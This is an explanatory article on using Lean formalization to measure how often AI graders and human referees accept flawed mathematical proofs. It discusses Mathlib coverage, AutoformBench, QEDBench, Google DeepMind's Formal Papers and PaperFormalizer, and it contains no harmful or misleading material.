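The grader's verdicts can narrow the range. Suppose Lean also leaves 100 valid proofs unresolved, and the grader accepts 158 of the 300 unresolved proofs. Even if all 142 proofs it rejects are invalid, it must have accepted at least 58 of the 200 invalid ones, and it accepted at most 158. Its false acceptance rate is then between 22.5% and 47.5%. But this calculation again requires knowing how many of the 300 are invalid. Without that number, the range is 9% to 53%.

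### Which fields does Mathlib cover?

*The Lean mathematical library* (2019) described much of Mathlib as undergraduate mathematics and called analysis one of its weaker points. Mathlib now has 2.5 million lines of code (Hales, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, 2026), but its coverage is still uneven. Wang wrote of "extreme variation across subfields" in *What is not yet in mathlib?* (2025) and asked for a general list of missing concepts, which did not exist.

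The Lean community has two lists of undergraduate topics. *Undergraduate mathematics in mathlib* follows the French curriculum and lists what Mathlib contains, including most of basic linear algebra. A companion page lists what Mathlib lacks, but Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Question about Undergraduate mathematics in mathlib*, found a topic on that page that Mathlib already contained. Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers, replied that the list is often out of date.

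Lists of famous theorems exaggerate how much mathematics has been formalized. In August 2026, Rothgang showed an audience 23 well-known theorems, from the Jordan curve theorem to the independence of the continuum hypothesis, of which, as far as he knew, only three still lacked a complete formal proof. Two of those concern the dynamics of maps from a circle to itself, and the third was Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic's model formalized soon afterwards. In the discussion that Wang started, Rothgang had warned that such lists do not represent research, because recent results seldom have names. Wang added that mathematicians mostly want to know whether the library has the definitions they need.

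Mathlib gained some basic definitions in statistics only recently. Convergence in distribution, which describes how the probabilities of a sequence of random quantities approach a limit, was added in October 2025. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) reports that a year later Mathlib also had the central limit theorem for independent real variables that share a distribution with finite variance.

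In algebra, the gaps are larger for advanced topics. Lee, Hwang and colleagues had six systems translate the statements of all 1,966 exercises in Dummit and Foote's *Abstract Algebra*, a standard graduate textbook. For 60 exercises, no system produced code that compiled, and 39 of these come from Chapters 10 to 18. The researchers attribute the pattern to definitions missing from Mathlib, for which the models tried to substitute guessed names. The best system, OpenAI's Codex, produced at least some code that compiled for 95.5% of the exercises, but a model judge rated only 51.2% of its files fully faithful. So even in a well-covered subject, the share of statements that compile overstates the share that a formal test can use.

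### What AutoformBench found

A thin library is less of an obstacle if the translator can write the missing parts. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal et al., 2026) tested this on 341 tasks from 24 advanced sources, mostly university course notes. Experts wrote each theorem in Lean, along with the definitions needed to state it, and other experts reviewed the result. Nine models received the Lean statement, the textbook's proof, and tools for searching Mathlib and running Lean. Each model could spend up to $200 per task.

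GPT-6 Astra solved 281 tasks (82%), and the next best model, Claude Opus 5, solved 211. All nine models solved the same 129 tasks, and 59 tasks went unsolved. The other models solved only one task that Astra missed.

Arnal and colleagues conclude that success depends less on the field than on the ability to build missing definitions and lemmas. About 73% of Astra's solutions introduced new definitions. Of the Lean code that its proofs relied on, 94% was in supporting definitions and lemmas, not in the proofs of the target statements. The more code Astra wrote for a task, the fewer models tended to solve it, with a correlation of −0.84.

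The conclusion about fields is only that the models have no clear specialties, since a stronger model is stronger in almost every field. Subjects still differ in how easy they are to formalize, as the results for six of the sources show.

| Source | Tasks | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-dimensional statistics | 25 | 25 | 25 | 21 |
| The Stacks Project (algebraic geometry) | 32 | 31 | 24 | 20 |
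| Number theory | 24 | 18 | 8 | 3 |
| Lie groups and Lie algebras | 28 | 18 | 12 | 8 |
| Algebraic topology | 16 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Elliptic curves | 27 | 11 | 7 | 4 |

Astra solved every task in statistics, where Mathlib's coverage is recent, but only 41% of those on elliptic curves. A test of graders that relied on Astra would therefore over-represent statistics. With Opus 4.8 as the translator, number theory would almost disappear from the sample. Two studies could report different error rates for the same grader on the same proofs because they used different translators.

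Running the translator again does little to fill the gaps. Arnal and colleagues ran two models three times on the same 72 tasks, and each model got the same result every time on 69 of them. Making a model continue helps more. In 1,327 of the 1,369 failed runs, the model stopped before using up its budget. When a model stopped after spending less than a tenth of its budget, the software usually prompted it to continue, and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 41 tasks only after such a prompt.

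AutoformBench has its own selection bias, because its designers looked for theorems that went beyond Mathlib but had enough related material there for a model to make progress. According to Lean's *Problems*, the organizers of another benchmark, Lean Eval, similarly prefer problems that can mostly be stated with existing Mathlib definitions. Because experts supplied AutoformBench's statements, its results also leave out failures to translate a statement. The 82% is therefore probably higher than the share of arbitrary graduate-level theorems that Astra could formalize from a textbook alone at the same cost.

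### When reweighting fails

Reweighting by field works only if, within each field, the grader is as accurate on unresolved invalid proofs as on settled ones. Suppose instead that in field B it still accepts 16 of the 40 settled invalid proofs but accepts 96 of the 160 unresolved ones. Its actual false acceptance rate is now (20 + 16 + 96)/400, or 33%. Reweighting still gives 25%, because none of the numbers in the formula has changed.

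Graders are probably less accurate on proofs that the translator fails to formalize. Gonzalez and colleagues cite earlier research in which model judges failed on problems they could not solve themselves. The models in AutoformBench also mostly failed on the same tasks. If the mathematics is too hard for a translator, a grader of similar ability may struggle with the same proof. Gaps in reasoning have a similar effect, since Lean cannot refute them and a grader may overlook them more easily than false steps.

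Some proofs are hard to formalize for reasons that hardly affect a reader. A two-line argument about an object that Mathlib doesn't define may require hundreds of lines of Lean, yet be easy to grade. A researcher can therefore group proofs by length and number of missing definitions as well as by field, and record why formalization failed for each unresolved proof.

The settled proofs can suggest whether the grader does worse on the unresolved ones. If it wrongly accepts 10% of the invalid proofs that needed little new Lean code but 30% of those that needed a lot, its error rate on the unresolved proofs is probably higher still. This comparison is not conclusive, because a long formalization also gives the translator more chances to silently repair an error. Experts have to read a random sample of the unresolved proofs to measure how the grader does on them.

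### Is the bias shrinking?

Formalization has advanced quickly. Hales recounts that in September 2025, Math Inc. needed human help whenever its system got stuck on the prime number theorem. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal et al., 2026) reports that by May 2026, researchers had translated large parts of 26 textbooks into more than 45,000 Lean definitions and theorems. In December, Google DeepMind released Formal Papers, a collection of research papers that AI had formalized. *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (Radar Digital, 2026) cites a count of 27,939.

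Higher coverage limits how much selection can bias the result, because the worst-case range is only as wide as the unresolved share. If Lean settled 90% of the invalid proofs in the example, the range would be 10 points wide instead of 50. But the recent advances mostly concern proofs of true theorems. A translator that could formalize every theorem in a textbook still could not refute a flawed proof whose steps are all true. Selection bias should therefore shrink faster for the false rejection rate, which depends on valid proofs, than for the false acceptance rate.

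A count of successes is also not enough to calculate coverage, which requires knowing how many papers the system tried and which fields the failures came from.

The code may not make the next paper easier to formalize, either. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) reports that Math Inc. used AI to formalize results on sphere packing while another team was already working on them. That team found that cleaning up the generated code was more trouble than starting again. Two projects are trying to produce reusable code. Formal Papers includes a shared library, and Tau Ceti is a Lean library that AI systems write under human direction.

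### Adding unproved results as axioms

For many of its papers, Formal Papers adds known theorems as axioms when the paper relies on them and the library has no formal proof of them. The project calls these axioms megatheorems and records which ones each paper depends on. Lean's acceptance then means that the paper's results hold *if* the megatheorems are true.

Stating cited theorems as axioms in Lean works well for testing graders. A referee normally accepts a published theorem that the author cites and checks only whether the author applies it correctly. Lean can do the same if the axiom has the same hypotheses as the theorem. If the written proof uses the theorem where one of those hypotheses does not hold, a faithful translation will fail at that step.

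The remaining risk is a badly stated axiom. Suppose a paper cites the theorem that every bounded sequence of real numbers has a convergent subsequence, and the translator forgets the word "subsequence":

```lean
import Mathlib

axiom bounded_converges (u : ℕ → ℝ) (h : ∃ C, ∀ n, |u n| ≤ C) :
    ∃ L, Filter.Tendsto u Filter.atTop (nhds L)
```

The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … is bounded but does not converge, so the axiom is false. Lean can derive a contradiction from it, and from that any theorem. A mistake in a shared axiom can affect every paper that uses it, rather than only the proofs of one theorem. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* warns that people still need to check how the megatheorems are stated.

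Axioms thus widen coverage, and the doubt they introduce is easier to deal with than an unresolved proof, since an expert needs to check each axiom only once. The axioms must come from earlier literature, because a pipeline that assumed the paper's own main lemma would leave the most important part untested. The study should also report results separately for proofs that use axioms, so that readers can see whether the grader's error rates differ on them.

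### Does a proof that can be formalized need a grader?

These corrections matter only if someone needs to grade informal proofs. In June 2026, Miranda argued that nobody does, because Lean can check a formalized proof, which leaves only the statement to judge. Miranda thinks that translating the statement is the hard part and that an AI agent can handle the proof. A panel of model judges may also share a mistake, whereas Lean's check does not depend on their opinions. Miranda prefers benchmarks such as VeriBench, which tests whether an agent can write a formal theorem that covers everything it should.

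Miranda's target was QEDBench, by Gonzalez and colleagues. It has 272 problems from ten fields of advanced undergraduate and early graduate mathematics. The researchers reworded the problems to make memorized answers less useful. Five models wrote solutions, and seven models marked them with two sets of criteria. One set allows steps that an expert would find trivial, while the other penalizes advanced theorems that a student on the course could not use without proof.

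Even GPT-5.2 Pro, which Gonzalez and colleagues considered the strongest grader, accepted 38.0% of the proofs that the experts failed. Llama 4 Maverick accepted 74.8% of them. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 72.2% of all proofs, the closest to the experts' 67.7%, but it accepted 39.6% of the proofs that they failed and rejected 12.3% of those that they passed. Switching to the stricter criteria hardly changed GPT-5.2 Pro's agreement with the experts, but this is a weak test of those criteria because the experts had used the other set.

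Miranda is right that statements need careful judging. Lee, Hwang and colleagues could automate most of the translation of their algebra exercises, but checking the statements took the most time, and two people had to approve each of the 430. Still, there are three replies to the claim that only statements need judging.

**Formal checks do not cover every proof.** AutoformBench gave the models expert-written statements, yet 59 of its tasks remained unsolved. More than half of OpenAI's 722 papers came without Lean code. This gap is narrowing, since Opus 4.8, from May 2026, solved 44% of the AutoformBench tasks and Astra, from September, solved 82%. Still, if people use graders mainly on proofs that Lean cannot settle, a formal test measures the graders on the wrong proofs. Benchmarks with expert marks, such as QEDBench, are needed to check whether the results carry over to the proofs that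 Lean cannot settle.

**Formalization costs money.** Lean's check, which Miranda calls free, costs nearly nothing to run, but writing the formal proof is expensive. The average AutoformBench run cost about $41, with successful runs averaging $28 and failed ones $57. These sums are trivial for an important theorem, but too high for a weekly problem sheet or for training that needs verdicts on millions of proofs. Prices will probably fall. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash attempted all 341 tasks for about $4,000, or $12 each, and solved 180. Cost is therefore a good reason to keep using graders, but probably a temporary one.

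**A formal proof does not certify the written argument.** Progress in formalization does not weaken this reply and may strengthen it. Arnal and colleagues ran two models with and without the textbook proofs. Opus 5 solved 204 tasks with them and 200 without, and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 136 with them and 133 without. Opus 5 solved 198 tasks both ways, so it could have produced a valid Lean proof of those theorems even if the textbook's proof had been wrong. Avigad and colleagues write that many of the formal proofs in OpenAI's October release also differ from the written ones, sometimes significantly.

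Miranda's proposal is therefore sound for finding out whether a theorem is true, but not for judging the written argument. Zeilberger (2026) reports that when Google DeepMind's system formalized one of his papers, it found a faulty step in the proof of a lemma and an easy fix. The lemma is true, so a judge who examined only its formal statement would have found nothing wrong.

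## What has formalization shown about human referees and markers?

In 1611, Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than about 74% of space, the share filled by a grocer's pyramid of oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, completed with Samuel Ferguson. It combined about 300 pages of text with about three gigabytes of computer programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of twelve referees. After four years, the referees were 99% certain that the proof was correct but could not certify it, because they had no way to check all the computer calculations and had run out of energy. The journal still published the paper in 2005.

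Hales had meanwhile started a project called Flyspeck to formalize the proof. The project finished in August 2014. It used the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle, and it confirmed the theorem, including the calculations that the referees could not check. But Hales and his colleagues had first reorganized the argument, and the formal proof follows the new version. In 2010, they published a list of errors in the original.

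Flyspeck showed that the referees were right to believe the theorem, but it did not formally establish whether the manuscript they read was correct. Their verdict also can't be recorded as a simple "accept" or "reject", because they declined to vouch for part of the proof. Finally, this is only one famous theorem, and measuring the accuracy of refereeing in general would require many ordinary papers.

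### Google DeepMind's Formal Papers

Google DeepMind's Formal Papers is the largest collection of such papers so far. Noles reports in *DeepMind turned 28,000 papers into code* that 94% of the collection's 27,939 papers date from 2020 or later and that 1,109 (4.0%) have a section headed "Refuted Key Results". This section appears in 2.1% of the mathematics papers and 5.9% of the computer science papers, which implies about 300 and 800 papers respectively.

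Published counts of the papers differ. *Google DeepMind obrací role a nechává AI prověřovat lidskou matematiku*, a reader's contribution by miho to a Czech technology site, gives a total of 25,031. With 1,109 flags, the share would be 4.4%.

Most of the papers come from a preprint server, where authors post work without waiting for referees. According to 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), a Chinese news report, Google's model Gemini 4 wrote the definitions, theorems and proofs in Lean. When it could not prove a statement, it sometimes looked for a counterexample and checked it in Lean, so a refuted key result is a claim whose Lean version is false.

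Google DeepMind describes the collection as experimental. Lean has accepted the proofs, and they contain no `sorry`, but people still need to check whether the formal statements match the papers. They also need to check that the megatheorems, the known results that the project adds as axioms, are stated correctly. A false axiom can let Lean prove anything, even the negation of a true theorem, so a misstated megatheorem could lead the project to flag a sound paper.

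The project also warns that a mismatch between a paper and its Lean version does not prove that the paper has an error. Radar Digital reports that the cause may be an assumption the author left implicit, a convention of the field, or a mistake in translation. The metadata that 新智元 describes include the tags "agent-reviewed" and "not-contacted", the latter meaning that nobody has yet asked the paper's authors.

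### A loss that never reaches its minimum

One of the flagged papers is about Bayesian learning, in which a program adjusts the probabilities of competing models as data come in. Parts of its argument assume that a loss function, which measures how badly a model fits the data, reaches a minimum. 新智元 describes a counterexample, a curve that keeps falling towards 0 as *x* grows but never reaches it.

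The function *e*⁻ˣ behaves in this way, and a short Lean proof confirms that it has no minimum:

```lean
import Mathlib

example : ¬ ∃ x : ℝ, ∀ y : ℝ, Real.exp (-x) ≤ Real.exp (-y) := by
  rintro ⟨x, hx⟩
  have h := Real.exp_le_exp.mp (hx (x + 1))
  linarith
```

For any *x*, *x* + 1 has a smaller loss, so a proof that begins "let *x*\* be the value with the smallest loss" assumes a number that does not exist. Losses with no minimum also occur in practice, for example in logistic regression, a standard method for sorting data into two classes. If a straight line separates the classes perfectly, larger weights always fit better, and the loss approaches 0 without reaching it.

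The assumption affected several of the paper's theorems. Gemini added the missing condition and proved corrected versions, and the project's notes treat the gap as repairable. In general, an author can close such a gap by requiring a continuous loss on a compact set, where the extreme value theorem guarantees a minimum, or by replacing *x*\* with a value whose loss is within a small distance of the greatest lower bound.

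Whether a referee should have objected depends on how the paper's readers understand its theorems. If everyone in the field assumes that a minimum exists, the Lean statement left out a hypothesis that readers would have supplied, and the counterexample doesn't affect the theorem they had in mind. If the author meant to cover cases like logistic regression with perfectly separated classes, the theorem is false. The counterexample and its Lean proof would be the same in both cases.

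### Why 4% is not the referees' error rate

Many of the papers in the collection had not passed review. For those that had, the project may have translated an earlier draft, with mistakes that the author corrected before publication. miho mentions both problems and describes two flagged papers that did pass review.

One of the two appeared in the *Journal of Modern Dynamics* in 2025 and concerns the long-run averages of complex numbers. In the flagged case, according to the paper, the averages should approach 1, but their real part stays at ½, so they are always at least ½ away from 1. The disputed claim is also in the published version. Gemini repaired this part with a different approximation method but found other problems that it could not repair.

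The second paper appeared in the proceedings of ICALP 2026, a conference on theoretical computer science. It adds a rule to a system for writing proofs and concludes that the system becomes more powerful. According to the automatic report, the new rule already follows from the old ones, which undermines three of the paper's claims. Both cases look like errors that referees missed, but a specialist would have to confirm them.

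Mistranslation could account for a large part of the other flags. Suppose 2% of papers have a false key result, and the translator turns a true key result into a false statement in another 2%. Half the flags would then be mistaken, even though the translator avoided this error in about 98% of papers.

The count of 1,109 also leaves out faulty proofs of true theorems, because Lean cannot refute a true theorem. According to miho, 75% of papers have milder notes from the project, on differences of wording or other lesser objections. Some of these notes may describe real gaps that a referee should have caught, and others may concern only notation. Until someone sorts them, the share of papers with a faulty proof could be well above 4%.

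Even if referees had accepted every paper and every flag were right, 4% would be the share of accepted papers that are flawed. The false acceptance rate also depends on how many flawed papers the referees rejected. The table shows two invented journals that accept the same numbers of sound and flawed papers.

| | Journal A | Journal B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound papers submitted | 700 | 500 |
| Sound papers accepted | 480 | 480 |
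| Flawed papers submitted | 300 | 25 |
| Flawed papers accepted | 20 | 20 |
| Flawed share of accepted papers | 4% | 4% |
| False acceptance rate | 7% | 80% |

Suppose Journal A's referees catch almost all flawed papers, while Journal B's catch one in five. Formalizing the papers each journal published would not reveal this difference.

The false rejection rate cannot be measured for the same reason. Some of the preprints in Formal Papers have probably been rejected by a journal, but the collection does not record referees' decisions. Even a list of rejections would not be enough, because journals reject many sound papers as uninteresting, and a rejection counts as false only if the referee called a valid proof wrong.

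The difference between fields is just as hard to interpret. Referees may miss more errors in computer science because computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, where referees have only weeks to read. The collection may also contain more unrefereed papers in computer science, or authors in that field may leave more conditions unstated.

A much smaller exercise without Lean gives more direct evidence that referees miss errors. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers in his research areas. The AI flagged mistakes in five, and he confirmed all five. If "a few dozen" means between 30 and 50, 10% to 17% of the papers contained a confirmed mistake.

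One of the five was his own 2023 paper. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found that the proof of Theorem 17 described certain maps incorrectly, although the theorem still seems to hold. A coauthor had pointed out the same problem months earlier. In other papers, the AI found counterexamples to the theorems.

Castillo-Ramirez chose the papers according to his interests and already doubted a calculation in his own paper, so the percentage may not apply to other papers. He also doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed. But because a mathematician confirmed each flag, each of these five cases is better evidence than an unchecked flag in Formal Papers. Checking also took little time, and he notes that a concrete counterexample to a lemma takes minutes to verify, while certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks.

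### Did Zeilberger's referees make a mistake?

The project found a faulty proof of a lemma in a paper by Noam Zeilberger that referees had accepted. In hindsight, Zeilberger found both the flaw and the correct argument obvious. He suspects that the referees read the passage a little too quickly because they believed the lemma, which is true, and he does not blame them. He thinks he would have caught the mistake if he had formalized the results from the beginning, as he and his coauthors did in later work.

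The referees were right if their job was to decide whether the lemma was true, but they made a false acceptance if it was to decide whether the written proof was valid. If their job was to advise the journal on whether to publish, finding the flaw would probably have changed little, since they would have asked for a small correction and still recommended the paper.

A study of referees therefore has to specify which of these judgments it is testing. The decision to publish is the easiest to obtain, but it reveals little about what a referee thought of any particular proof. A referee's written report is better, especially if it lists the proofs the referee checked line by line. Many referees read closely only the parts they find doubtful or important. A formal check covers every proof, so it will find mistakes in passages the referee never claimed to have verified.

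Zeilberger's explanation also suggests that people do something like silent repair. A reader who already believes a lemma may supply the correct argument without noticing that the written one is different. If a translator fixes the same mistake, the formal label will match the referee's verdict, although both are wrong. In this case, the system reported the change, and the author could confirm it.

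### Asking the author

*PaperFormalizer* (2026) presents a system that makes the author's confirmation part of formalization. It splits a paper into definitions, assumptions and results and records their dependencies. Before any translation into Lean, a model checks whether each statement has exactly one sensible reading. If the context makes the meaning clear, the model writes that reading down as an explicit assumption, which the author can edit or remove. If not, the system stops and puts a question to the author in ordinary mathematical language.

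The reviewing model may report a result as wrong only if it has a counterexample that fits the paper's setting. If the only counterexamples are degenerate cases that readers would exclude anyway, such as a variance of zero, the model adds a condition instead. When a repair would substantially change a main result, the author can accept the repair, decline it, ask for a different one, or withdraw the finding as a misreading of the paper.

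The system's developers tried it on three of their own papers. One estimates the effect of a treatment when an unobserved disturbance is extreme. Five of its seven results did not hold as printed, and the errors came from two independent sources. The system also made explicit 94 interpretations of the text and flagged four other points that only the authors could settle, such as whether a constant may depend on the sample size. In another of the three, 15 of 29 results needed some revision.

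The counterexample to the first paper's identification formula shows what kind of mistake can survive proofreading. The paper assumes that whether people get the treatment is independent of how much they would benefit from it. Suppose a coin toss decides who is treated, and each person experiences a disturbance of size *W*, which is at least 1 and occasionally huge. For treated people, the benefit is *W*. For untreated people, the benefit they would have had is

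> *T*(*W*) = (1 − *W*⁻³)^(−1/3)

The sizes follow the rule that *W* exceeds *w* with probability *w*⁻³, and *T* is chosen so that *T*(*W*) follows the same rule. The two groups therefore have the same overall distribution of benefits, and the assumption holds. But when *W* is huge, *T*(*W*) is close to 1, so among people with extreme disturbances, the treated half would benefit enormously and the untreated half hardly at all. The formula relies on the treated people's outcomes and gives 3/2, but the true effect, averaged over both halves, is 3/4.

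The authors accepted a repair that adds several conditions. The most important is that, among people with the same disturbance, the treated and untreated would benefit equally from treatment on average. The example satisfies everything the paper had assumed, so the error can't be attributed to ambiguity, and a researcher could safely label the printed result "incorrect".

Other replies would call for different labels:

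| Author's reply | What to do with the flag |
|---|---|
| The finding misreads the paper. | Drop it and translate the statement again. |
| The statement was unclear, and this is what it means. | Check the proof again with that reading. |
| The statement is true, but the proof is wrong. | Label the proof "incorrect". |
| The statement is false as printed. | Label the result "incorrect". |

Authors are biased judges of their own papers. An author who has just seen a counterexample may decide that the theorem was always meant to exclude it. A study could reduce this bias by asking authors what they meant before showing them the counterexample, and by having a second mathematician check their answers against the text. An author may also accept an extra condition because it is harmless, without agreeing that the original was wrong, so a click on "accept" is not enough to label the original as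 wrong.

The Lean code from such a run certifies the revised paper. Labels for the version the referees read have to come from the list of findings, which *PaperFormalizer* keeps along with every added condition and repair. If the review happened before submission, the referees never saw the original. The best material for testing referees would be a manuscript exactly as submitted, with the referees' reports and the author's replies.

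Outside experts can correct translations too. *Paper2Lean* (2026) formalized 20 papers in mathematical optimization, and its developers corrected the results by hand before releasing them. The corrected code is 110,910 lines long, or about 5,500 lines per paper, so doing this for thousands of papers would take a lot of work. Twenty papers from one field are also too few and too similar to represent refereeing in general.

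Writing to the authors about each of the 1,109 flagged papers in Formal Papers would be manageable by comparison. Their replies would show how many of the flags are right, but not how many errors the project missed. To estimate that, experts would also have to read a random sample of the unflagged papers. The replies could go in the kind of public record that Castillo-Ramirez would like each paper to have, which would list reported mistakes and show whether anyone has confirmed or fixed them. These records would also provide labels for testing referees.

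### Proofs that examiners have already marked

No published study seems to have formalized exam or olympiad scripts to check the marks people gave them. LeanSide and FaithSieve come closest, but both use human judgments as the standard.

Exam scripts have two advantages over journal papers. Examiners mark every script, including the bad ones, so a researcher can measure false rejections as well as false acceptances. The problems are also fixed in advance, so one carefully checked Lean statement per problem can be used for hundreds of answers.

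The study would need the mark each marker gave before any discussion. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, official markers called coordinators settle each score with the leader of the student's team, so the final score reflects a negotiation. The study would also need a cut-off for which scores count as accepting a proof, because Olympiad markers give 7 points for a complete solution and may take off only one for a small slip. A strict formal check fails a proof with a small slip as well as one that deserves no points, so the researchers would have to record how serious each error is.

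The translation would also have to follow the marking scheme. The translator should be able to use any theorem that students may cite without proof, but must not take from Lean's library a theorem that students are supposed to prove. Whoever types up a handwritten script may also correct mistakes in it. Lean can refute a bad answer only where the student has written something false, so experts would have to read many of the remaining scripts.

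Trained markers probably make few mistakes, so their error rate is hard to measure. If they wrongly gave full marks to 6 of 300 flawed scripts, the estimated false acceptance rate would be 2%, with a 95% interval from 0.9% to 4.3%. The labels would also have to be more accurate than the markers, and LeanSide is far from accurate enough for this. Suppose the markers' real rate is 2%, but 3% of the scripts labeled "incorrect" are sound and rightly received full marks. The apparent rate would then be about 5%, and most of the apparent mistakes would be errors in the labels.
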